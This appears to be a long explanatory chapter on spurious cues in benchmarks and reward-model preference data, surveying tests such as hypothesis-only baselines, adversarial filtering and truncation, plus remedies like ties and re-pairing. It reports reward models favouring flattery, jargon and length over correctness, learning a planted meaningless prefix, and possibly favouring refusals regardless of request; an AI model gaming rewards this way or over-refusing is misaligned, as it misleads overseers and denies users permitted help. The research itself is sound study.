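In some of the best-known early cases, people wrote the wrong answers. The task in the Story Cloze Test, released in 2016, is to choose which of two endings fits the first four sentences of a story. Crowd workers wrote both the right and wrong endings, and being asked for a wrong one changed the way they wrote. In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the style of the endings, and it picked the right one about 72% of the time without using the stories.

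Researchers found the same problem a year later in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the dataset SNLI, crowd workers had written a hypothesis of each kind for every premise. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier only the hypotheses, and it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used a negative word such as "nobody". Adam Poliak and colleagues, who tested ten datasets in the same year, called such a model a hypothesis-only baseline. This is a partial-input test, which checks whether a model can pick the right answer with part of the input hidden. A model can pass by using cues like these negative words, much as a test-wise student would.

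A cue in this sort of data can strongly predict the label without being a shortcut that models rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava examined MNLI, a similar dataset, and found that the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the premise contained a word such as "always" and the hypothesis a word such as "never". But when they edited this pattern out of sentence pairs, they found no clear effect on the answers of BERT or RoBERTa, two language models trained on the dataset. They had only 27 usable edits, so they could have missed a small effect.

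### Adversarial filtering

Rowan Zellers and colleagues tried to prevent the problem when they built SWAG, a 2018 benchmark of 113,000 questions. Each question describes a scene from a video and asks which of four endings comes next. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers chose among them with a method they called adversarial filtering:

1. The language model writes many more wrong endings for each question than the benchmark needs.
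2. The researchers pick a few at random as provisional distractors and split the questions into a training part and a held-out part.
3. They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the held-out part, they replace the distractors that the classifier easily recognises with candidates that it finds more convincing.
5. They split the questions again and repeat the process until the classifier does little better than chance.

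The method can remove only cues that the classifier can detect. Suppose a program writes wrong answers about vitamins, uses the word "niacin" too often and always leaves off the full stop. If the classifier reads words but ignores punctuation, the method will replace niacin answers until the word no longer predicts a wrong answer. The classifier will then perform at chance, although the missing full stops still identify every wrong answer. A classifier that read punctuation would detect this cue, but the method couldn't remove it, because none of the program's candidates ends with a full stop.

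Filtering can also introduce mislabelled negatives. A machine-written ending that happens to be right is very convincing, so the filter tends to keep it. Zellers and colleagues therefore had people check the endings afterwards.

SWAG's filter was a set of small classifiers that used features such as length, word choice and grammar. When the benchmark came out, people got 88% of the questions right and the best model got 59%. About two months later, BERT scored 86%. Zellers and colleagues then hid the scene descriptions and trained BERT on the endings alone. It still scored 75%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the endings contained many cues that the small classifiers had missed.

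HellaSwag replaced SWAG in 2019, using BERT as the filter and a better language model to write the wrong endings. People scored about 96% on it and BERT scored 47%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95%. That score alone doesn't show whether the gain came from a better understanding of the scenes or from cues that BERT couldn't detect. Similarly, a developer who filters rejected responses in preference data with a small classifier learns little about the cues available to a much larger reward model.

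### Hiding the prompt

The partial-input test for preference data hides the prompt. A developer can train a new classifier on the responses alone to measure how much they reveal about which one was preferred. Alternatively, the developer can remove the prompt from a finished reward model's input to measure how much that model depends on the prompt.

Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on responses to grade-school mathematics problems, using only 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, and no information about length or content. It scored a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo 2 pairs, and 100% of the time for a second pair of models, which they included to show how bad the problem can get. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier had no access to the mathematics, so it separated the responses by formatting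 alone. A developer who had checked only the lengths of the OLMo 2 responses would have seen nothing wrong.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested trained reward models in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores, but changing numbers in a solution or disrupting its reasoning changed them significantly. They conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent. However, worked solutions usually repeat the numbers in the problem, so a model may be able to check much of the reasoning without the problem statement.

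Many preference pairs have the same weakness as test material. "A deficiency of thiamine causes beriberi" is true and "A deficiency of niacin causes beriberi" is false, regardless of the question. A model that knows about vitamins can pick the right one without seeing the question, so its success isn't a sign of an artifact.

Hiding the prompt can also conceal an easy cue, so data that contains one can still pass the test. Suppose every rejected response is the right answer to some other question in the dataset, like the sentence about the Danube. The chosen and rejected columns then contain the same responses, and a classifier given only the responses can do no better than guess. Given the prompt as well, it can get nearly every pair right by checking whether the prompt and the response share a word such as "beriberi".

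### Identifying the generator

Another test is whether a classifier can identify the model that wrote a response. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues collected eight models' answers to 799 open-ended prompts, with each model from a different family. Their classifier used formatting, grammar, word choice and a numerical summary of meaning, and they tested it on responses to prompts it hadn't seen. They then repeated the test on altered versions of the responses.

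| Version of the responses | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Paraphrased in full by a language model | 72% |
| Without opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

In the original responses, word choice alone identified the model 80% of the time, compared with 52% for layout, length and punctuation. Cleaning up the formatting of a preference dataset therefore removes only some of the traces that show which model wrote a response.

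The classifier had more trouble telling related models apart. For pairs of models from Meta's Llama family, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also paired three small models with the larger models they had learned from. Accuracy for these pairs was 75%, 78% and nearly 100%, so training a small model on a larger one's output doesn't guarantee that they write alike. These figures are for single responses, and a judge who sees one response from each model has more evidence.

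Identification depended on the task. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the model with 95% accuracy for arguments and advice and 85% for explanations. Accuracy fell to 36% when the models rewrote a given text and 39% when they combined given sources. A prompt that fixes most of the content leaves less room for a model's own habits.

Knowing which model wrote an answer helps a judge only if the model predicts the label. In the Olmo 3 pairs the match is perfect, so a program that could distinguish the two models' outputs would judge every pair correctly without being able to answer any of the questions.

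Knowing which model wrote a response can predict the label even when people choose the better response. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and pick the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. In the newer version, seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair comes from two different models. A simple classifier based on word use identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time. The paper then compares several ways of predicting which description people preferred, using a score similar to accuracy.

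| What the judge received | Score |
|---|---|
| Lengths of the two descriptions | 56.1 |
| Names of the two models that wrote them | 65.5 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 |
| Text of the descriptions (fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model) | 66.5 |
| Text, video frames and sound (fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model) | 66.8 |

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names, the score of the judge that saw only names dropped to 47.3.

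People preferred the most successful model's descriptions 79% of the time and the least successful one's 32%. Some of that gap may come from real differences in accuracy, so a model's name may be a partly legitimate clue to which description is better. But a judge can score almost as well by recognising the more successful model as by reading the descriptions and watching the clip, so its score doesn't show that it checked either description against the video. The researchers suggest balancing the data so that the two models in each pairing win equally often and their names carry no information about the label.

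### Keeping only the opening

Another test cuts off the end of each response to find where chosen and rejected responses differ. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three widely used preference datasets with shortened responses and measured the models' accuracy on the older RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
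|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Reward models trained on the first half of each response did about as well as those trained on the whole, or better. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth. DPO training gave a similar result. The language model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent rose from 21.5% before training to 24.9% with full Skywork responses and 25.2% with the first halves.

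Accuracy on some types of question changed much more than the totals did. With Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on the benchmark's chat questions fell from 81% to 70%, while accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 70% to 81%. With RLHFlow data cut to 50%, reasoning accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. Shifts this large suggest that the shortened data taught the models something different, or that results vary a lot between training runs.

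An opening can be informative because it contains the answer rather than because of an artifact. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where each response states its answer in the first sentence. The opening is then the best part to judge. Their method also preserves relative length, one of the most common cues. If one response is twice as long as the other, it still is after both lose 60% of their text. Cutting every response after the same number of words would hide the difference, provided that both were long enough.

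Truncation is a stricter test when developers know where the error is. If a program inserts a mistake by changing only the last step of a worked solution, the openings of the two responses are identical, and a classifier that sees only the openings can do no better than guess. If a language model rewrites the whole solution to include the mistake, the openings may differ. A classifier that can pick the chosen response from the opening has detected a trace of the rewriting, because the mistake comes later.

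### Searching for patterns automatically

All these tests can reveal that a cue exists, but most don't identify it. Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o read unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. A second language model checks that the code matches the description. They then run the code on every example and keep a pattern only if its association with the label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

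An odds ratio measures the association between a pattern and a label by comparing the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. In one section of *RewardBench 2*, for example, 82% of the responses over 300 words were wrong answers, which gives odds of 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. The odds ratio was 6.4, so the odds for shorter responses were 4.6/6.4, or 0.71. This means about 42% of the shorter responses were wrong, compared with three quarters of all responses in that section.

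The table below lists their results for each section of the benchmark alongside Malik and colleagues' account of how they obtained the responses. "Altered instructions" means that Malik and colleagues changed the model's instructions to get a wrong answer. The last column gives one pattern from each section, with its odds ratio.

| Section | How models produced the responses | Prompts | Surviving patterns | Example |
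|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Altered instructions | 102 | 195 | Wrong answers begin with "The", "A" or "An" (2.6) |
| Focus | Altered instructions for the wrong answers | 495 | 163 | Wrong answers exceed 300 words (6.4) |
| Safety | Ordinary attempts and altered instructions | 450 | 61 | Right answers contain an apology (25.5) |
| Factuality | Ordinary attempts and altered instructions | 475 | 3 | Right answers have section headings (2.8) |
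| Math | Ordinary attempts | 183 | 4 | Right answers offer to "help you solve this step by step" (22.7) |
| Precise instruction following | Ordinary attempts | 160 | 0 | – |

The two sections that relied on altered instructions have by far the most patterns, and the two with only ordinary attempts have almost none. The number of prompts doesn't explain this, since Ties has the fewest prompts and the most patterns. But six sections on different subjects can't establish the cause, and the counts exaggerate the contrast because many overlapping patterns, such as "over 300 words" and "over 350 words", are counted separately. Factuality is an encouraging exception, since only three patterns survived even though some of its wrong answers came from models told to make subtle errors.

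Several of the patterns are not artifacts. In the Safety section, the right response to each prompt is a refusal and the three wrong ones comply, so the right answer usually includes an apology. The large odds ratio points to a different weakness in this section, where a reward model could do well by favouring refusals regardless of the request. In the Ties section, one pattern is the names of the Hogwarts houses in *Harry Potter*, presumably the correct answers to one of the questions. So someone still has to read the list and decide which patterns have no bearing on correctness.

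### Right answers without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, dispute the common view that a high score on a partial-input test proves the data is flawed. They gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions from 1,000 items in each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

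The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while choosing answers to ARC items. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models ruled out false options, recalled relevant facts or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed at the question and then picked the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

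These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. In one, they planted cues among the options and found that the explanations mentioned the cues. They still treat the explanations only as soft evidence, and they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

Reading the explanations can still help locate a faulty item. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer to a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead. The original item broke the rule that options should be similar in kind.

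The objection applies most strongly to large language models, which have learned enough to reconstruct a question. It hardly applies to Curci and colleagues' classifier, which received only counts of formatting marks. If a classifier that can't determine the answer still picks the chosen response, it must be using some other difference between the columns. If only a model with knowledge of the subject succeeds, developers need more evidence, which they can get by training it on one generator's wrong answers and testing it on another's for the same kind of question. Its accuracy should fall if it relied on a habit peculiar to the first generator rather than on knowledge of the subject.

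### When a search finds nothing

A simple classifier's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. SWAG's small classifiers scored roughly at chance on data where BERT could pick most of the right endings without seeing the scene. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on the precise instruction following section of *RewardBench 2*, and none passed. They note that the section may have no surface cues, or may have cues that their patterns can't express. A line of code can count bullet points or look for a phrase, but it can't easily recognise a hesitant tone.

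A small sample can also hide a cue that a model could learn from a large one. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones. By Curci and colleagues' formula, it predicts the label 55% of the time. In a check of 100 pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the result could easily be mistaken for chance. Over 200,000 training pairs, the standard error is about 0.1 points, and the feature is a consistent signal that a model can use to lower its loss.

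## Whether trained models rely on these cues

A cue in preference data does no harm if the trained model ignores it. The argument that models will use such cues has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones.
2. Models tend to learn easy features, such as length, before hard ones, such as which vitamin prevents beriberi.
3. Generators leave easy features in the responses they write.

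If all three premises hold, a model trained on synthetic negatives will tend to learn to recognise the generator instead of the mistake. The third premise has good support, since simple classifiers can often identify the chosen response from its formatting or length, although some kinds of data contain few such cues. The first premise is largely mathematical, and the second is the hardest to test.

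### What the loss rewards

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse DPO for models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They divide the features into core ones, which determine which response is better, and spurious ones, which don't. The reward margin is then

margin = β × (core weights × core differences + spurious weights × spurious differences)

The loss depends only on the total, so training can lower it through either part. A spurious feature can gain weight because it is more common in chosen responses, like the full stop in the earlier example, or because it correlates with a core feature. If the more accurate response in a pair is usually longer, for example, training gives length some of the weight that should go to accuracy. Both effects come from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove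 them.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that if an artifact and true quality are perfectly correlated in the training pairs, the data can't show which of them determines the label.

One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each response in a tie counts as the winner half the time, so the loss is the average of the losses for the two orders. This average is 0.69 when the model scores the responses equally and rises to 0.95 (the average of 0.20 and 1.70) when the scores differ by 1.5. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to score the two responses equally. Ties whose responses already have equal scores have no effect, so Moya and colleagues look for the most useful ties instead of adding them at random.

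### Why an easy feature might crowd out a hard one

The first premise describes an incentive to use cues, but a model that already judges the facts well may gain little from them. Likewise, a model that already relies on a cue may gain little from learning the facts, because the Bradley–Terry loss flattens as the margin between the two scores grows. If length alone produces a margin of 4 on the pair of answers about vitamins, the slope of the loss falls to about one twenty-eighth of its value at equal scores, and training on that pair does very little to teach the model about vitamins.

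Relying on a cue works best when the cue has no exceptions. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, and the model gives the longer response a margin of 4. In the other 20%, the margin is −4 and the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.98, so training on those pairs pushes the model strongly toward some other way of judging. There may be no such exceptions when one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one.

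The slope explains why the feature a model learns first has an advantage, but it doesn't show that this feature will be an easy one. None of the experiments below tracks the order in which a model learned features. The closest evidence is how quickly the loss falls on different kinds of pairs.

### Pairing a model's answers with GPT-4o's

*More is Less* compares several kinds of synthetic pairs with human-labelled ones. Wang and colleagues used six base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs. The safety experiments used prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset of potentially harmful requests, and varied only the method of building the pairs.

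They then tried to get each model to comply with 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. In the table below, a reward model picked the "best" and "worst" responses, and the averages are over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
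| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| The one people preferred in the original dataset | The other one in the dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
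| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

For all six models, the attack rate was lowest when both responses in each pair came from the model itself. It was about 40 points higher when one of the two came from GPT-4o.

When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model itself wrote both the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0, but on the self-generated pairs the scores overlapped. The researchers conclude that the GPT-4o pairs let the model lower its loss through surface features without learning much about safety.

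Across the six models and seven datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier was moderately successful at separating the columns. They were high when it separated them almost perfectly, and they also rose when it could hardly separate them. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the latter case the two responses may barely differ in safety, or the labels may contradict one another. A developer who selected the least separable pairs could therefore end up with pairs from which a model learns nothing.

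These results fit the shortcut explanation, but wrong labels could also explain them. In the first three rows of the table, the model's own response was always the rejected one, whether or not it was unsafe. The models had already had safety training, so some of these responses were presumably proper refusals. Marking them as rejected could teach a model to refuse less often even if it learned no shortcut. When a reward model picked the best and worst responses from eleven models, including GPT-4o, the attack rate was only 8 points higher on average than with self-generated pairs. Better labels could explain much of that improvement, but so could weaker cues, because each model could then supply both chosen and rejected responses.

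Wang and colleagues tested three possible cues by removing them from the pairs in the first row, where one model had an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two columns, 60% after removing stray formatting such as list symbols and speaker labels, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the changes clearly helped. The models may have used a subtler cue, or the labels may have been the problem.

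The results also depend on how safety is measured. A cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the pairs from eleven models did best or tied for best on all six base models, ahead of the self-generated pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, because the cruder measure counts even a harmless answer as a successful attack if it lacks a refusal phrase, but the ranking of the two best methods isn't certain.

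The method of building pairs made little difference to average scores on general tasks. Wang and colleagues trained the six models again, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, and gave them five standard tests of knowledge and common sense. For each base model, average scores under the different methods were within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Some scores on individual tests differed more. Mistral v0.3 scored 0.47 on MMLU and 0.39 on a test of common falsehoods when trained on the original dataset, and 0.37 and 0.50 when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o. Similar averages also don't rule out shortcuts, since a model can learn to prefer GPT-4o's style and still answer multiple-choice questions as well as before.

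### What reward models memorize

Using human labels doesn't remove the problem, because the responses people compare also come from models with recognisable habits. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets in which users rated responses to their own prompts. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models, while those in Community Alignment all came from one.

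The researchers trained a reward model, built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They could then calculate the pair's counterfactual memorization:

memorization = average probability of judging the pair correctly after training on it − the same average without training on it

If the reward models give the right response a probability of 0.95 when they have trained on a pair and 0.93 when they haven't, the difference is 0.02, and what they learned from other pairs is enough to get this one right. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40, the difference is 0.55. The models then get the pair right mainly because they trained on it, and what they learned from other pairs leads them to favor the wrong response.

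Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and agreement with the user, and added information about the users and models. They trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and calculated how much each one contributed. They say the strongest determinant in PRISM is which model wrote the response. In their discussion, however, they rank the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses first.

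The reward models never saw the names of the models that wrote the responses, so they must have picked up differences in writing. When the response from the generally less popular model had won, they did much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. One would expect this if they had learned which models people usually prefer and then memorized the exceptions.

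Length followed a similar pattern. The reward models generalized well to pairs in which the longer or more complex response had won, and had to memorize those in which it had lost. In PRISM, pairs with high memorization often had very short chosen responses, some of them a single word.

The same model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so reward models can't use model identity as a cue, but they seem to rely on a different peculiarity of the dataset. They did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result.

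The findings for PRISM are associations, because the researchers didn't edit any responses to see whether the scores changed. The features accounted for 39% of the variation in memorization. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had only five reward models that hadn't seen it. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but developers often use much larger reward models.

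### Changing one feature at a time

To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the rest of the response the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five stylistic features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They tested three general-purpose language models used as judges and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, a mixture of preference datasets whose labels they treat as human preferences.

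For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite the new version to remove the exaggeration, and compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in a pair, a judge couldn't separate them by noticing that one was a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better.

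The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The researchers also calculated the point-biserial correlation, which examiners use to assess distractors, between a response having a feature and being preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favour them, and −0.12 for people judging the same pairs, who slightly disliked them.

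Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They suggest that training turns small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

The experiment can't show how strong the preferences are, because it mostly counts which response wins. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for jargon and subtracts 1.5 for a factual error. Jargon would rarely matter on ordinary pairs, but it would decide every pair that differs only in jargon. A model can therefore choose the jargon-filled response almost every time in this test without giving jargon much weight.

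The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual augmentation, which adds training pairs where a suspected cue points to the wrong answer. They selected pairs in which neither response had the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on the older RewardBench hardly changed.

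Disagreement rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had chosen formatted answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so the correction went too far.

This method can also introduce a new cue. GPT-4o rewrote all the new rejected responses and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could lower its loss by detecting the rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' responses, to limit the effect of the change in the data.

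### Correct answers in a plainer style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised it by 0.19, to 4.66.

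The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on general chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The Normal score covers the three in which both responses have the same style, the Easy score covers the three in which the right response has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score covers the three in which the wrong response does.

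For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times and kept an incorrect answer, so the wrong responses are natural errors. For the chat section, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its correct answers, and people checked the results.

One of the best reward models at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists its other scores as 89.0% on Easy and 74.7% on Normal. All three scores come from the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from how the responses are paired. The benchmark therefore provides causal evidence that this model gives a higher score to the more elaborate version of an answer.

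It's less clear that style alone is responsible. GPT-4o produced the short versions by summarising the detailed ones, so they also contain less information. In the chat section, the short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350. This difference may be why Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels flagged so many of the hard chat items. Comparing the two detailed versions is a better test of style, because they are supposed to differ only in formatting.

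RM-Bench also can't show where a reward model's preferences come from. The Skywork model was trained on a mixture of sources, so its preference for detail could come from human labels as easily as from synthetic negatives.

### Planting a cue in the training data

A stronger test is to add a new cue to the training data and see whether the model learns it. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues took a large preference dataset, labeled partly by people and partly by models, and added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen responses. They did not change the rejected responses.

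The cue was of little use over the whole dataset. A judge that picked the response with the prefix when there was one, and otherwise guessed, would be right 55% of the time. But when the prefix was present, it was almost always in the chosen response.

The researchers then had a language model write 8 or 64 responses to each new prompt, added the prefix to some of the responses at random, and had the reward model pick the best. Responses with the prefix made up a larger share of the winners than of all responses, even though the randomly assigned prefix had nothing to do with quality. This is direct evidence that a reward model can learn a meaningless cue from a minority of its training pairs and then rely on it when choosing responses.

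### Re-pairing responses across prompts

Liu and colleagues also used the planted prefix to test a remedy. For each prompt, they took the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts, which gave them four borrowed responses. They then added two kinds of pairs:

- Each of the prompt's own two responses beats each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight pairs.
- Any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six pairs.

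This balances the cues. In the earlier example, 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones end with a full stop. The prompt's own responses and the borrowed ones therefore both end with a full stop 60% of the time on average, so the full stop doesn't help a judge with the eight new comparisons. Across those eight pairs and the original one, a judge that relied on full stops would be right about 53% of the time, down from 80% on the original pairs.

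The method doesn't require knowing what the cues are. In the prefix experiment, the reward model trained on the expanded data was less likely to favour responses with the prefix. In the main experiment, which had no planted prefix, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

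The researchers also used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. The language model trained with the new reward model wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%. Leaving out the ties still gave 51.7%, so most of this gain didn't depend on them.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that training on the expanded data reduced the use of one planted cue. Their claim that it removes the artifact's influence on preferences altogether is too strong, because a model could still learn to prefer a response on the right subject and, when both are on the right subject, to pick the one with the full stop. The new pairs don't contradict this rule, because at most one response in each pair is on the right subject.

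### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* uses altered responses to decide how much each training pair should count. The original pairs come from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset. Liu and colleagues made edited versions of each chosen response with simple rules, such as removing headings, repeated sentences or overconfident phrases, and discarded edits that changed too much. During training, they repeatedly measured how far the edits moved the reward margin and how often they made the rejected response win. These figures add up to a sensitivity score, s, which sets the weight of the original pair:

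weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose removing the headings lowers a pair's margin from 1.5 to 0.9. The change is 0.6, so the pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.4. If the margin stays at 1.5, the pair keeps its full weight, even if the chosen response has far more headings than the rejected one.

The table below gives results on RM-Bench for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B.

| How the researchers weighted the pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
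|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| By sensitivity before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| By sensitivity after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| By sensitivity, with regular updates | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

For the larger Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the Hard score from 49.8% to 54.4%.

The Easy score hardly changed and the Normal score rose, so the reward model also seems to have become better at judging content. If it had only stopped favoring elaborate answers, it would have done better on Hard and worse on Easy. The fixed weights failed, so uneven weights alone don't help, and the pairs that are sensitive at the start are apparently not the ones that cause problems later. This suggests that reliance on cues develops during training, although it doesn't show that the model learns cues before anything else.

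The gain may have a simpler explanation. Margins usually grow during training, and a large margin has more room to change when the response is edited. The method may therefore work partly by giving less weight to pairs that already have large margins, whatever the cause. Shuffling the weights among pairs with similar margins would test this.

Using the edited responses as extra training pairs made the results slightly worse. With Qwen3-4B, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on these pairs and to 73.8% with a larger one. Counterfactual versions of a response can thus be more useful for diagnosis than for training, at least when simple rules produce them.

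### Editing quality instead of style

The opposite approach is to teach a reward model what matters and leave the style alone. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the qualities a good answer to a question should have, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. The improved versions become chosen responses, and the damaged versions become rejected ones.

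Since rewrites appear in both columns, signs of rewriting don't reveal the label, although the instruction to damage an answer may leave its own traces. Srivastava and colleagues also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, the thiamine and niacin answers would tie as responses to a question about the Danube.

They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, judged by a language model. They compared their method with ordinary training and with re-pairing across prompts. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for a version of Gemma-2-9B that reads both responses together.

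| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Re-paired responses | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Edited qualities and ties | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

The researchers also tested the reward models on responses with changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation or irrelevant text. Their method did better than re-pairing on 21 of 23 kinds of change, despite not training on any of them. The method did worse without the ties, so training the reward model on quality alone wasn't enough to make it ignore everything else.

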